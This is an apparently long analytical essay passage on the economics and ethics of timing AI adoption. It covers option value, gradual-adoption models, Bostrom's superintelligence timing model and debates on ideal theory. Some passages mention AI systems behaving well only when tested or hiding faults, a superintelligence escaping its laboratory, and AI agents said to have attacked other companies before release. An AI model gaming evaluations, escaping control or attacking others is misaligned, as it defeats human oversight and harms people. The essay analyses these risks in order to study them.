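0.9 × (1 + 10) − 0.1 × 20 = 9.9 − 2 = 7.9

OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment has this form. Waiting would be worth nothing, because the government would know no more after ten years than it does now.

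Fisher and Hanemann called this "dependent learning" and agreed that it strengthens the case for some development. Their example was oil off the coast of California, where nobody can be sure how much there is without drilling exploratory wells. But they thought environmental harms were usually different, since biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. Economists can't determine from theory alone whether people can learn only by developing, or how much development it takes.

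Finally, suppose the harm never shows at small scale. The trial then yields 1 whether or not the technology is safe, and the government adopts it everywhere on the strength of that success:

1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = 1 + 9 − 20 = −10

This is worse than adopting the technology blindly at the start, because the government runs the same risk and gets fewer benefits. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence is like this, and illustrate it with their story of the mock dictator. A government that knew the harm appeared only at full scale could keep the technology at one tenth for both periods and collect 2. But it couldn't learn this from the trial, because a clean result looks the same whether the technology is safe or harmful only at full scale.

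People who disagree about trials can express their disagreement as a single number, the chance that a trial would reveal the harm if there is one. In this example, running a trial and expanding after a success is better than doing nothing if that chance is above about 56 per cent. The trial therefore makes sense to someone who thinks AI's faults will nearly always show early, but not to someone who expects a capable AI to hide them.

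### When expecting to learn more favours doing more now

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that people who expect to learn more later should be more cautious today in some decisions, but not in all.

Expecting to learn more is a reason to hold back when a choice is all-or-nothing and nobody can reverse it, like adopting the technology everywhere in the example. The same is true of one choice of degree that Epstein studied, in which a planner decides how much farmland to pave over for highways. The more the planner expects to learn before the next round of building, the less land the planner should pave now.

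Expecting to learn more later isn't always a reason for a saver to spend less now. Suppose someone has £100,000 to live on for three years. Whatever they invest at the end of the second year is equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter. They can't recover money they have already spent. If they will learn which will happen before deciding how much to spend in the second year, should they spend less in the first?

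Expecting better information gives the saver a reason to keep more money back, because they will be able to use it well. But it also makes their later years look better on average, which is a reason to worry less and spend more now. In Epstein's model, which effect is stronger depends on how much the saver dislikes risk. Using his formulas, a saver who dislikes it only mildly (a "relative risk aversion" of one half) would put aside about £71,900 in the first year without the information and £73,800 if they expected to get it. For a saver with a risk aversion of 2, the amount falls from £71,100 to £70,300, so the prospect of better information leads them to spend more now, which they can't undo.

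The planner's case differs from the saver's because paving a field affects the future only by removing a choice, while spending money also leaves the saver poorer in every later year, whatever they learn. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher later found in *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, though they didn't claim it always holds.

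Deciding whether to switch on a superintelligence that nobody could control is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so Epstein's result supports caution there. A government deciding how quickly to spend a fixed budget for safety research faces a choice more like the saver's. Even if scientists will know much more in five years, that doesn't settle whether the government should spend less this year.

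### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. One of them, Business & Finance notes, was the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, then built a model to find out whether slowing down a promising technology ever makes sense. They made these assumptions:

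- Every sector of the economy can switch to the new technology, which improves faster than the old one.
- The technology may have a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster will strike at some unknown time.
- After a disaster, some of the sectors that switched will be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to stop using chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.
- The more capable the technology is, the more damage it does in a disaster.
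- People become more confident that it is safe as time passes without a disaster, whether or not anyone is using it.

Under these assumptions, a sector should switch once the immediate gain is larger than the expected loss from being trapped. In their numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, and half the sectors using the technology can't switch back. At the start, a sector that switches therefore has a 0.5 per cent chance per year (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5) of being trapped in a disaster. The chance is small, but the damage is between one and five times what the sector produces, and it goes on for ever.

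If no disaster happens, the 20 per cent falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage switch first, and adoption speeds up as people grow more confident. Every sector has switched after about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and after almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Its dangers also grow faster, and when most of its benefits lie far in the future, people lose little by starting a few years late. Both reasons depend on a disaster causing large damage. If the technology would still produce more than it destroys after a disaster, faster growth is a reason for a sector to switch to it sooner.

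The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so switching gains nothing at first. With growth of 0.6 points, no sector switches for about 18 years under the rule. A technology that was much better from the start would spread sooner. The model also requires the technology's growth rate to stay below the rate at which people discount the future, 4 per cent a year in the example, which rules out the explosive growth some people expect from advanced AI.

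Their last assumption favours delay the most, because under it people can learn everything they need without using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman thought this reasonable because people can often recognise possible misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledged that people might learn more from early use, and left that case for later work.

They also found that companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, since they bear only part of the damage. Some high-risk sectors might even adopt it before safer ones. For example, a social media platform could profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, so it would be among the first to adopt the technology when it should be among the last. The government could correct this with a separate tax for each sector. If it didn't know enough to set those taxes, it could still help by letting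 low-risk sectors choose freely and making high-risk ones wait.

### Gans on learning through use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes the assumption about learning and reaches a different answer. In its model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so there is no learning without adoption.

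Suppose AI brings benefits of 10 per period and has a 40 per cent chance of also doing damage of 30 per period. Adopting it everywhere is worth 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2 in the first period, so a government that could never learn whether AI is safe would refuse. But full adoption reveals whether it is safe, and a government that can reverse course will continue only if it is. The second period is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, and the two periods together are worth 4. Such a government should adopt AI quickly, even though it expects a loss in the first period.

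If the government can't reverse course, it should often adopt AI in only part of the economy at first. With a 30 per cent chance of harm, a government that couldn't learn would adopt AI everywhere, because the benefit of 10 per period exceeds the expected harm of 9. A government that can learn does best to start with about 58 per cent of the economy, so that less of it is stuck if the harm appears. With a 34 per cent chance of harm, a government that couldn't learn would never adopt AI, but one that can learn should start with about 49 per cent.

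Gans compared this with the "lab learning" that Acemoglu and Lensman had assumed, in which people learn at a fixed rate without adopting anything. The table shows how each kind of learning changes the amount of AI a government should adopt at first, compared with a government that can't learn. An optimistic government is one that would adopt AI even if it could learn nothing more.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
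|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less, pessimists may adopt more |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists adopt less, pessimists don't change |

Much therefore depends on which kind of learning is possible. Gans thought that lab learning works when a product behaves the same way outside the lab, as drugs and building materials usually do. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A short trial might show that AI makes students' essays harder to grade but miss the benefits of personal AI tuition over several years. Lab learning would also fail if an AI behaved well only when it detected a test, though the trial would then make the AI look safer than it was.

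Gans was mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he compared to the harms people had feared from earlier computers and the internet. A country can discover these harms through use and survive to respond, so his argument does not apply to a harm that kills everyone. He also wanted governments to support several different designs of AI so that they could switch if the leading design proved harmful, much as Collingridge had recommended for power stations.

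People can probably learn about most real technologies both by using them and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In the model, a company decides how fast to scale a technology up and can't scale it back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares less about harm to others or gains more from success. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company will learn or how reckless it is.

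They proved that the regulator can get the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the technology may grow in each period and moving the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information. The company may go more slowly if it learns something worrying, but it can't go faster. A regulator who follows this rule has no reason to abandon it later, so companies can't gain by waiting for the regulator to give in.

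Koh and Sanguanmoo thought that the 2023 call for a pause was, in hindsight, premature, because people had learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which had not caused significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked other companies. Their theorem doesn't depend on this opinion, but it does assume that the regulator can say how likely the technology is to be dangerous. They left open where the limit should be and who should enforce it.

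### Planning without agreed probabilities

All these models start from a probability of harm, so people who disagree about it will get different answers. In the example at the beginning, at a 4 per cent chance of harm, adopting now is better than waiting; at 7 per cent, it is worse than waiting but better than nothing; and at 10 per cent, it is worse than nothing. People's estimates for AI differ by far more than that, and a single person's estimate can change just as much, as David Dalrymple's did. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 per cent by taking the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10 per cent, and doubling it to allow for lesser disasters. The models also leave out things that matter to the choice, such as the people who would die waiting for a technology that could have saved them. Bostrom includes these deaths in his model of how long to delay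 superintelligence.

Under deep uncertainty, planners can look for a policy that does tolerably well across many possible futures instead of the best policy for one forecast. Robert Lempert of RAND helped develop a method for this called robust decision making. Its aim, he writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), is "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions". Analysts simulate a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, look for what the futures where it fails have in common, and change the plan to deal with those conditions. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), planners already use the method for water supplies, energy and coastal protection.

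In the example, suppose officials accept the 10 per cent chance of harm but disagree about how people would find out about it. They could adopt the technology now, wait one period, or run a trial and expand if no harm shows. The table gives the value of each plan, assuming that a trial would reveal the harm in every case but the last.

| How the harm works | Adopt now | Wait | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
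| Research can reveal it | −2 | 9 | 7.9 |
| Only use reveals it, but people can stop it at low cost | 16 | 7 | 9.7 |
| Only use reveals it, and nobody can undo it | −2 | 0 | 7.9 |
| It appears only at full scale | −2 | 0 | −10 |

No plan is best in every row. One way to choose is to pick the plan whose largest *regret* is smallest, where regret is how much worse a plan does than the best plan in the same row. The largest regret is 11 for adopting now (in the first row), 10 for the trial (in the last row) and 9 for waiting (in the second row). By this rule the officials should wait, though by a small margin. If they could rule out the last row, the trial's largest regret would be 6.3 and they should choose the trial.

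This method doesn't require probabilities for the rows, but someone still has to decide which rows to include. Officials who never think of a harm that appears only at full scale will confidently choose the trial. The problem Collingridge called "ignorance" is as serious here as it is for Arrow and Fisher.

The officials could improve the trial by expanding in stages and deciding beforehand which warning signs would make them stop. Suppose that half the time, these signs would reveal a hidden danger before the technology reached full scale. In the last row, the trial would then be worth 1 + 9 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 0 instead of −10. Its largest regret would fall to 6.3, and it would become the best choice even though the officials had not ruled out the last row. Planners call such signs *signposts*, and they call a plan *adaptive* if it sets the signs and the responses to them in advance.

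Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) looks for a rule for how much computing power to set aside for safety research. It considers 13 versions of the world, which differ in, for example, how productive the research is and how well its lessons carry over to stronger models, and picks the rule whose worst regret across them is smallest, measured in percentage points of the probability of catastrophe. But all 13 versions use the same basic formulas for the danger from AI, so people who reject those formulas have little reason to accept the rule.

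*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that present policies on advanced AI "fail to take failure seriously" because they concentrate on preventing accidents and contain few plans for coordinating a response if prevention fails. It warns that governments and companies may be paralysed in a crisis, or have to improvise, unless everyone has agreed on signposts and responses beforehand.

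*Radical Optionality* (LawAI, 2026) introduces an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well if AI becomes much more powerful. Bullock (2026) explains that this means hiring experts, protecting whistleblowers and making companies report on the risks of their systems. These measures cost little and would be useful in many possible futures. Bullock accepts that libertarians may worry the government will use its new abilities to regulate where there is no need, and that people who already think the benefits of strict rules outweigh the harms will want more.

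The proposal would keep the government's options open, but it might not preserve everyone else's. Arrow and Fisher's option exists only until someone takes the irreversible step, and under this plan companies could keep building more powerful AI while the government was still hiring. A reader of Bullock's article also asked how the government would know when to stop preparing and start regulating. If AI's abilities keep growing as fast as METR's measurements suggest, and officials check for a signpost only once a year, AI could go far past it between checks.

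## How long to delay superintelligence

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might be able to prevent most of these deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts them as a disadvantage of waiting. He prefers to compare building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with fatal heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, because people who refuse to build it will still grow old and die. The patient might do well to wait for a better surgeon, but will die if they wait too long.

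*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. On this view, human extinction is bad because it would kill about eight billion people, and the loss of all later generations doesn't count. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse this view all things considered. He thought it was one part of a complicated question and wanted to study it separately.

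### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. People now alive can expect to live about 40 more years, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of those 20-year-olds die each year, so someone who always faced that risk would live roughly another 1,400 years on average.

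If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

At a risk of 97 per cent, people can expect 3 per cent of 1,400 years, or 42 years, which is slightly better than 40. At 98 per cent, they can expect only 28 years.

This result depends heavily on how much superintelligence improves medicine and who benefits. If people could expect 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33 per cent. If only 3,000 billionaires got the treatment, average global life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours.

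The calculation also values a distant year of life as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Bostrom allows for both in later versions. Under his formulas, discounting future years at 3 per cent a year lowers the limit from 97 to about 44 per cent, because 40 more years are then worth only about 18 years today, and 1,400 only about 33. The limit rises to 72 per cent if life after the launch is also twice as good, then falls to 61 per cent if people also value extra years less the more of them they already expect.

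### Waiting while the risk falls

People could also launch superintelligence later, once safety research has made a launch less dangerous. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year while people keep dying at a rate of 2.5 per cent a year.

A simplified version, which ignores the value of the years people live before the launch, shows how this works. All that matters in it is the chance that a person will still be alive when a launch succeeds. Let *P* be the chance that launching now would kill everyone, *s* the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, and *m* the rate at which people die of other causes. Waiting loses a fraction *m* of the possible beneficiaries each year. It also lowers *P* by *sP* a year, which raises the chance of success, 1 − *P*, by a fraction *sP*/(1 − *P*). People should wait as long as this gain is larger than the loss, and launch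 when the two are equal:

*sP*/(1 − *P*) = *m*

Solving for *P* shows that they should launch when the risk has fallen to *m*/(*m* + *s*).

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and *m* is 2.5 per cent. If *s* is 10 per cent, people should launch when the risk reaches 20 per cent, after about nine years. A person then has a 64 per cent chance of living to see a successful launch, compared with 50 per cent if the launch happened at once. If *s* is 100 per cent, people should wait until the risk falls to 2.4 per cent, which takes only about three years. If *s* is 1 per cent, they shouldn't wait at all, because a year's delay would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, and 2.5 per cent of people would die during it.

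The wait is therefore shorter when progress is fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work, and also when it is slow, because too many people die for each small gain in safety. With these numbers, the longest wait is a little over nine years, when *s* is about 8 per cent. There is no reason to wait if *s* is 2.5 per cent or less.

The full model also includes the years before the launch, which changes the answers only slightly. The table shows the best wait without discounting.

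| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The figure of 14.3 years in the published table is a misprint for 31, as a reader found by recalculating it in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

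With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, discounting at 3 per cent lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. If, in addition, people value extra years less the more they have, it rises to 8.4 years. After 8.4 years, the launch would still have about a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone. If safety research made no progress at all, people following this version of the model would launch immediately, at a risk of 50 per cent.

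Another reader of the paper worried that people might never reach the launch date. If the model gives a wait of three years, and they run it again a year later for the people then alive, it might give three years again. But the risk will have fallen by then, so the second calculation gives two years. Someone following the model is waiting for the risk to fall to a certain level, and the date is a forecast of when safety work will achieve that.

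The best launch date also depends on a person's age and health. In the simplified version, with a starting risk of 50 per cent and *s* at 10 per cent, someone who expects to live 10 more years should want to launch now, while someone who expects to live 60 more should want to wait about 12.5 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain and often less time to wait.

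People who think about 70 years make a full life would want superintelligence launched later, since the young would have more to lose from a disaster and the old would have less to gain from success. Bostrom thinks they are confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

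### Pausing before or after the system exists

The timing model assumes that someone could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom then divides the wait into the time before anyone can build a sufficiently capable system and any pause between building it and putting it into wide use. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers could then test the real system under tight restrictions, increase its abilities slowly, and use it to help with their work. Progress would slow again once they had solved the easier problems.

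In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the next five years, and 2 per cent from then on. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it is about 35 per cent after the first stage, 26 per cent after the second and 20 per cent after the third. The best pause is then about 16 months, to the end of the second stage. If the risk starts at 80 per cent, the best pause is a little over six years, to the end of the third stage.

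Most of the pauses he calculates end exactly where he assumed progress would slow down. Their lengths depend on his guesses about how long each stage will last, so they are poor evidence that a real pause should take 16 months. The general pattern is more believable, because people have the most reason to wait while waiting makes them safer quickly.

The same reasoning can favour building the system sooner. Suppose it is five years away, and safety research until then would reduce the risk by only 5 per cent a year. Safety will improve quickly in the early stages after the system arrives, whenever that is, so an extra year of research beforehand would lower the risk at launch only from about 26 to 25 per cent. That would raise the chance of success by about 1.8 per cent, while 2.5 per cent of people would die during the year. If people could have the system at once, Bostrom's advice, which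 he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build it and then pause for 16 months.

The advice depends on how much researchers can learn beforehand. If each year of earlier research cut the risk by 10 per cent instead of 5, an extra year would raise the chance of success by about 3.5 per cent and be worth the wait. The advice also depends on the initial risk. If that is 80 per cent or more, the best plan in this scenario is to take the full five years and then pause for at least another two.

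In his newsletter *Import AI 445*, Jack Clark of Anthropic suggested that critics might compare a late pause to catching a falling knife. People who pause too early gain little, but they lose their chance if they wait too long. They would also have to recognise the right moment while AI was improving very quickly, and there may be no clear moment. Bostrom accepts that superintelligence may arrive through many small releases but expects the same trade-offs to apply.

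A more serious weakness is that the system in his model can do no harm until people launch it. Before OpenAI released its agents, they attacked Hugging Face and other companies. If a superintelligence had a 1 per cent chance of escaping and killing everyone for each month a company kept it in its laboratory, the best pause in the simplified version of his scenario would shrink from 16 months to about five. Yudkowsky and Soares would object more strongly, since they think the first critical try could come before anyone decides to launch.

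Dangers outside the laboratory could also shorten the best pause. If AI that was not quite superintelligent helped terrorists make biological weapons, for example, more people would die during the wait. In the scenario with a starting risk of 80 per cent, doubling the death rate cuts the best pause from about six years to two and a half. A medical breakthrough would lengthen it. If people's chance of dying fell during the pause to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 3.

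Several readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom never estimated how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine was without superintelligence. This matters because his case for hurrying depends on there being no other way to save most people now alive. He replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but that it had been slow so far. He also thought weaker AI might speed it up, and saw this as another reason to pause late.

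### Responding to tests

People will probably not know how dangerous the first superintelligence is. In the last version of Bostrom's model, the initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. If the true risk is 30 per cent when they run a test, the system has a 30 per cent chance of failing it.

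The average risk starts at 50 per cent and falls to 40 per cent by the first test, after about two months. If the system passes, people should lower their estimate to about 24 per cent, because safer systems pass more often. If it fails, they should raise it to about 64 per cent. One pass is weak evidence, since a system with a 64 per cent risk would pass more than a third of the time. A series of passes or failures is much stronger evidence.

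The best plan is therefore a rule for choosing when to launch based on test results, so nobody can name the launch date in advance. In the scenario described earlier, people without tests would do best to launch after 3.9 years, however risky the system was. With tests, they would launch after an average of 1.4 years if the system's risk had started at 1 per cent, and 8.9 years if it had started at 99 per cent. Testing raises the overall average wait to about five years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent.

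In another scenario, where later safety research goes faster, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the average risk, because people no longer hold back systems that keep passing them. By the model's measure, tests improve the outcome in all eight scenarios, but never by more than 4 per cent. Bostrom attributes the small improvement partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

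The rule assumes, however, that a system can't cheat on the tests. A real system that behaved well only when tested would pass every time, and people following the rule would launch it early. Bostrom also points out that tests help only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom says that his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy. They treat the launch date as something people can simply choose, but real attempts to delay AI could fail in many ways. He lists more than a dozen:

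- A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help.
- Research may move to secret projects or less careful countries. If governments exempt national security, it may move to the military.
- Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends.
- Governments may need so much power to enforce the pause that they become more authoritarian.
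- A short pause may turn into a permanent ban. When the date arrives, a new group of decision-makers may have its own reasons to put it off again.

He worries least about a company using its lead over rivals to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority, and it ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the current lead at a few months, which might cover the four months of fastest progress in his scenario but not the full 16 months. For a longer pause, the leader would have to persuade its rivals to stop too, or governments would have to step in.

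A moratorium in one country could last longer, but it carries more of the dangers Bostrom lists. An international ban, like the one MIRI proposes, could prevent research from moving elsewhere if countries enforced it well. Bostrom fears it would also be the hardest to end, because development could not continue anywhere else. He is more open to a limited agreement in which the United States and China stop their large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that they have stopped.

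One reader replied that most of the list describes pauses that have failed, and that a successful pause would also stop work on better chips and algorithms and end only when experts agreed that it was safe to continue. MIRI's proposal includes limits on this kind of research. But governments can't guarantee that a pause will succeed, so they have to consider how likely each failure is. Bostrom gives no estimates. The late pause he favours could also fail in several of these ways, which weakens the case for hurrying to reach it.

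### People left out of the calculation

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, wrote that he had learned a great deal from Bostrom but found this paper reckless. He objected that most people care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives, including future generations. He thought they would reject even a 1 per cent risk of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also complained that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence.

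Häggström did not think the paper's disclaimers excused it. He argued that Bostrom could tell critics he was only working out what one moral view implies, but was still responsible for publishing this analysis first and putting off the one that counts future generations. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader predicted that people would quote the comparison with surgery as a vague argument for speed, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. He also wrote that people can study the consequences of a choice without first settling who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the risks of an operation and leave the decision to the patient. This is a fair defence of the calculations, but a patient can refuse surgery even if other patients want it, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk, including those who had refused.

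On preferences, Bostrom replied that people who want their children to have long lives have a reason to delay, but people who want to save their parents have a reason to hurry. He also thought that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. His critics accepted this, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

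Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also represent the share of the population that dies at launch. If so, the first calculation would favour killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. But for anyone who cares about the future of humanity, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is even worse, because killing 97 per cent of people would leave survivors who could have children and rebuild.

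Bostrom replied that he did not mean to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, although he had headed his table of these limits "Acceptable AI-risk". He said the calculation shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that his later versions include some of what it leaves out. He added that people may have reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected deaths are equal. Killing some people so that others can live for centuries also creates great inequality, which many people think is bad in itself.

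The reply answers the charge that Bostrom would approve of the killing, but the model still has a problem because the objection also works with lower numbers. In the version with discounting, a better life afterwards and diminishing value for each extra year, the limit is still about 61 per cent. People who would refuse to kill three-fifths of humanity to benefit the rest must rely on a principle that the model lacks, and that principle might also rule out the gamble.

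Bostrom himself gave the best-known argument for putting future generations first. His paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) considers how many people could live if humanity spread through space, and concludes that safety matters far more than speed. If civilisation could last a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth as much as adding 10 million years to it, so even a very long delay would be justified if it achieved that. Bostrom had planned to study the timing of superintelligence from this point of view too, but he put it off to keep his later paper on timing from growing longer, and has said he might never do it.

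Even a little concern for future generations changes the results greatly. The reader who found the misprint asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait for people now alive is eight months, and they can expect to live 1,120 years. If they accepted 1,008 years instead, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 to 6 per cent.

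For someone who cares only whether humanity survives, the simplified formula still applies, but *m* becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity. If *m* is 0.1 per cent, *s* is 10 per cent and the starting risk is 50 per cent, the best wait is about 39 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 1 per cent. For someone who counts only people now alive, it is nine years. The two views differ most when safety research is slow. If *s* is 1 per cent, people who count only those now alive should launch at once, while people who want humanity to survive should wait about 170 years, by which time everyone now alive would be dead. They should still launch eventually, because the other dangers remain. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence in the end, after a very long delay.

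## Must the goal be known before the first step?

Bostrom's calculations count a launch as a success if people go on to live longer and better lives, but they don't specify what kind of society those people should live in. Political philosophers have argued about the more general question of whether reformers need to know what a perfect society would be like before they can improve their own one step at a time.

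### Sen's case for comparing what is available

The American philosopher John Rawls thought the ideal should come first. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he looked for the principles of a perfectly just society, assuming that nearly everyone would follow them and that conditions were favourable. He thought people needed these principles before they could work out what to do in a real society, where many break the rules. *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View* (Carroll, 2016) quotes his later remark that until people identify the ideal, theory about what to do in real societies "lacks an objective".

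The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen disagreed. In his lecture *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2008) pointed out that people can find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is higher than both. Similarly, Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft could tell that abolishing slavery would make the eighteenth-century world more just, although many other injustices would have remained.

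Sen also argued that knowing the ideal would not be enough to rank real societies, because they fall short of it in different ways. One country censors its newspapers and feeds everyone, while another has a free press and hungry children. A perfect society would have neither fault, so knowing what it looks like doesn't settle which fault is worse. In the book, Sen added that resembling the best option is different from being good. Someone who prefers red wine to white may like either of them better than a mixture, even though the mixture is more like red wine than the white is.

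Sen accepted that comparison cannot rank every option. His book describes three children who quarrel over a flute. One is the only child who can play it, another is poor and has no other toys, and the third made it. Sen thought each had a serious claim and that impartial people could still disagree about who should get the flute. But people who back different children can agree that locking the flute in a cupboard would be worse than giving it to any of them.

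### A step up the wrong mountain

In "Ideal and Nonideal Theory" (2010), the political philosopher John Simmons defended Rawls by extending Sen's comparison. Someone who always walks uphill will reach the top of the hill they are on, but that hill may be small. Simmons argued that the relative height of two lesser peaks matters conclusively only if both are on equally good routes to the highest one. In a passage that Carroll quotes, he wrote that starting without an ideal "is simply to dive blind".

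One of Sen's examples was the more than 40 million Americans who had no medical insurance. Covering them would clearly be an improvement. But if the government did this by making employers buy private insurance for their staff, it might create a large industry and millions of fairly contented customers, who would then resist a public system that served everyone better. A reformer who hoped for the public system might do better to hold out for it, though the delay would harm the health of people without insurance.

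Revolutionary communists carried this reasoning much further. According to the Niskanen Center's *How political idealism leads us astray* (2016), they fought the reforms that led to European social democracy because they knew the reforms would improve workers' lives and feared that workers would then settle for them. But Simmons, following Rawls, required each step towards the ideal to be morally permissible as well as likely to work.

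*Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) raises the related question of whether to sacrifice one generation so that later ones can live in a more just society. It argues that people need a theory of perfect justice to answer such questions.

These objections show that reformers should compare where their steps are likely to lead, as well as the steps themselves. They don't quite show that reformers need to know what perfection is. Someone choosing between the two insurance plans has to judge what each would be like in thirty years, but can then compare those two futures in the way Sen recommended. Sen said that a series of improvements need not end at the best possible society. Much of his disagreement with Simmons therefore depends on how well people can judge societies that are very different from their own.

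### When half a reform is worse than none

A society can also get worse as it becomes more like the ideal. In an economist's ideal economy, certain conditions hold everywhere. For example, companies compete in every industry and pay for any harm they do to others. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of these conditions can't be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse.

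Suppose a single company makes all of a country's dye and pollutes a river in the process. At a price of £*p* a tonne, its customers buy 100 − *p* tonnes a year. Each tonne costs £20 to make and does £30 of damage to the river. The company earns most by charging £60 and selling 40 tonnes. Competition would drive the price down to £20 and raise total sales to 80 tonnes. The government could break up the company, impose a pollution tax of £30 a tonne, or do both. The table shows the country's total yearly gain, after subtracting the damage to the river.

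| | No pollution tax | Pollution tax |
|---|---|---|
| One company | £1,200 | £938 |
| Competing companies | £800 | £1,250 |

Breaking up the dye monopoly without taxing pollution doubles the pollution, while taxing pollution without breaking up the monopoly makes dye even scarcer. Each reform does harm by itself, though the two together give the best result. If the government can't tax pollution, it should leave the monopoly alone.

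A reformer who tried one change at a time and kept only improvements would never get beyond £1,200. A reformer who knew the ideal and took one step towards it would do damage at first, and the damage would last if the next step failed. A government that begins with the tax gains £50 a year if competition follows and loses £262 a year if it doesn't, so it should begin only if it is more than 84 per cent sure of finishing. It could avoid this risk by making both changes on the same day.

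### Gaus and the landscape of many peaks

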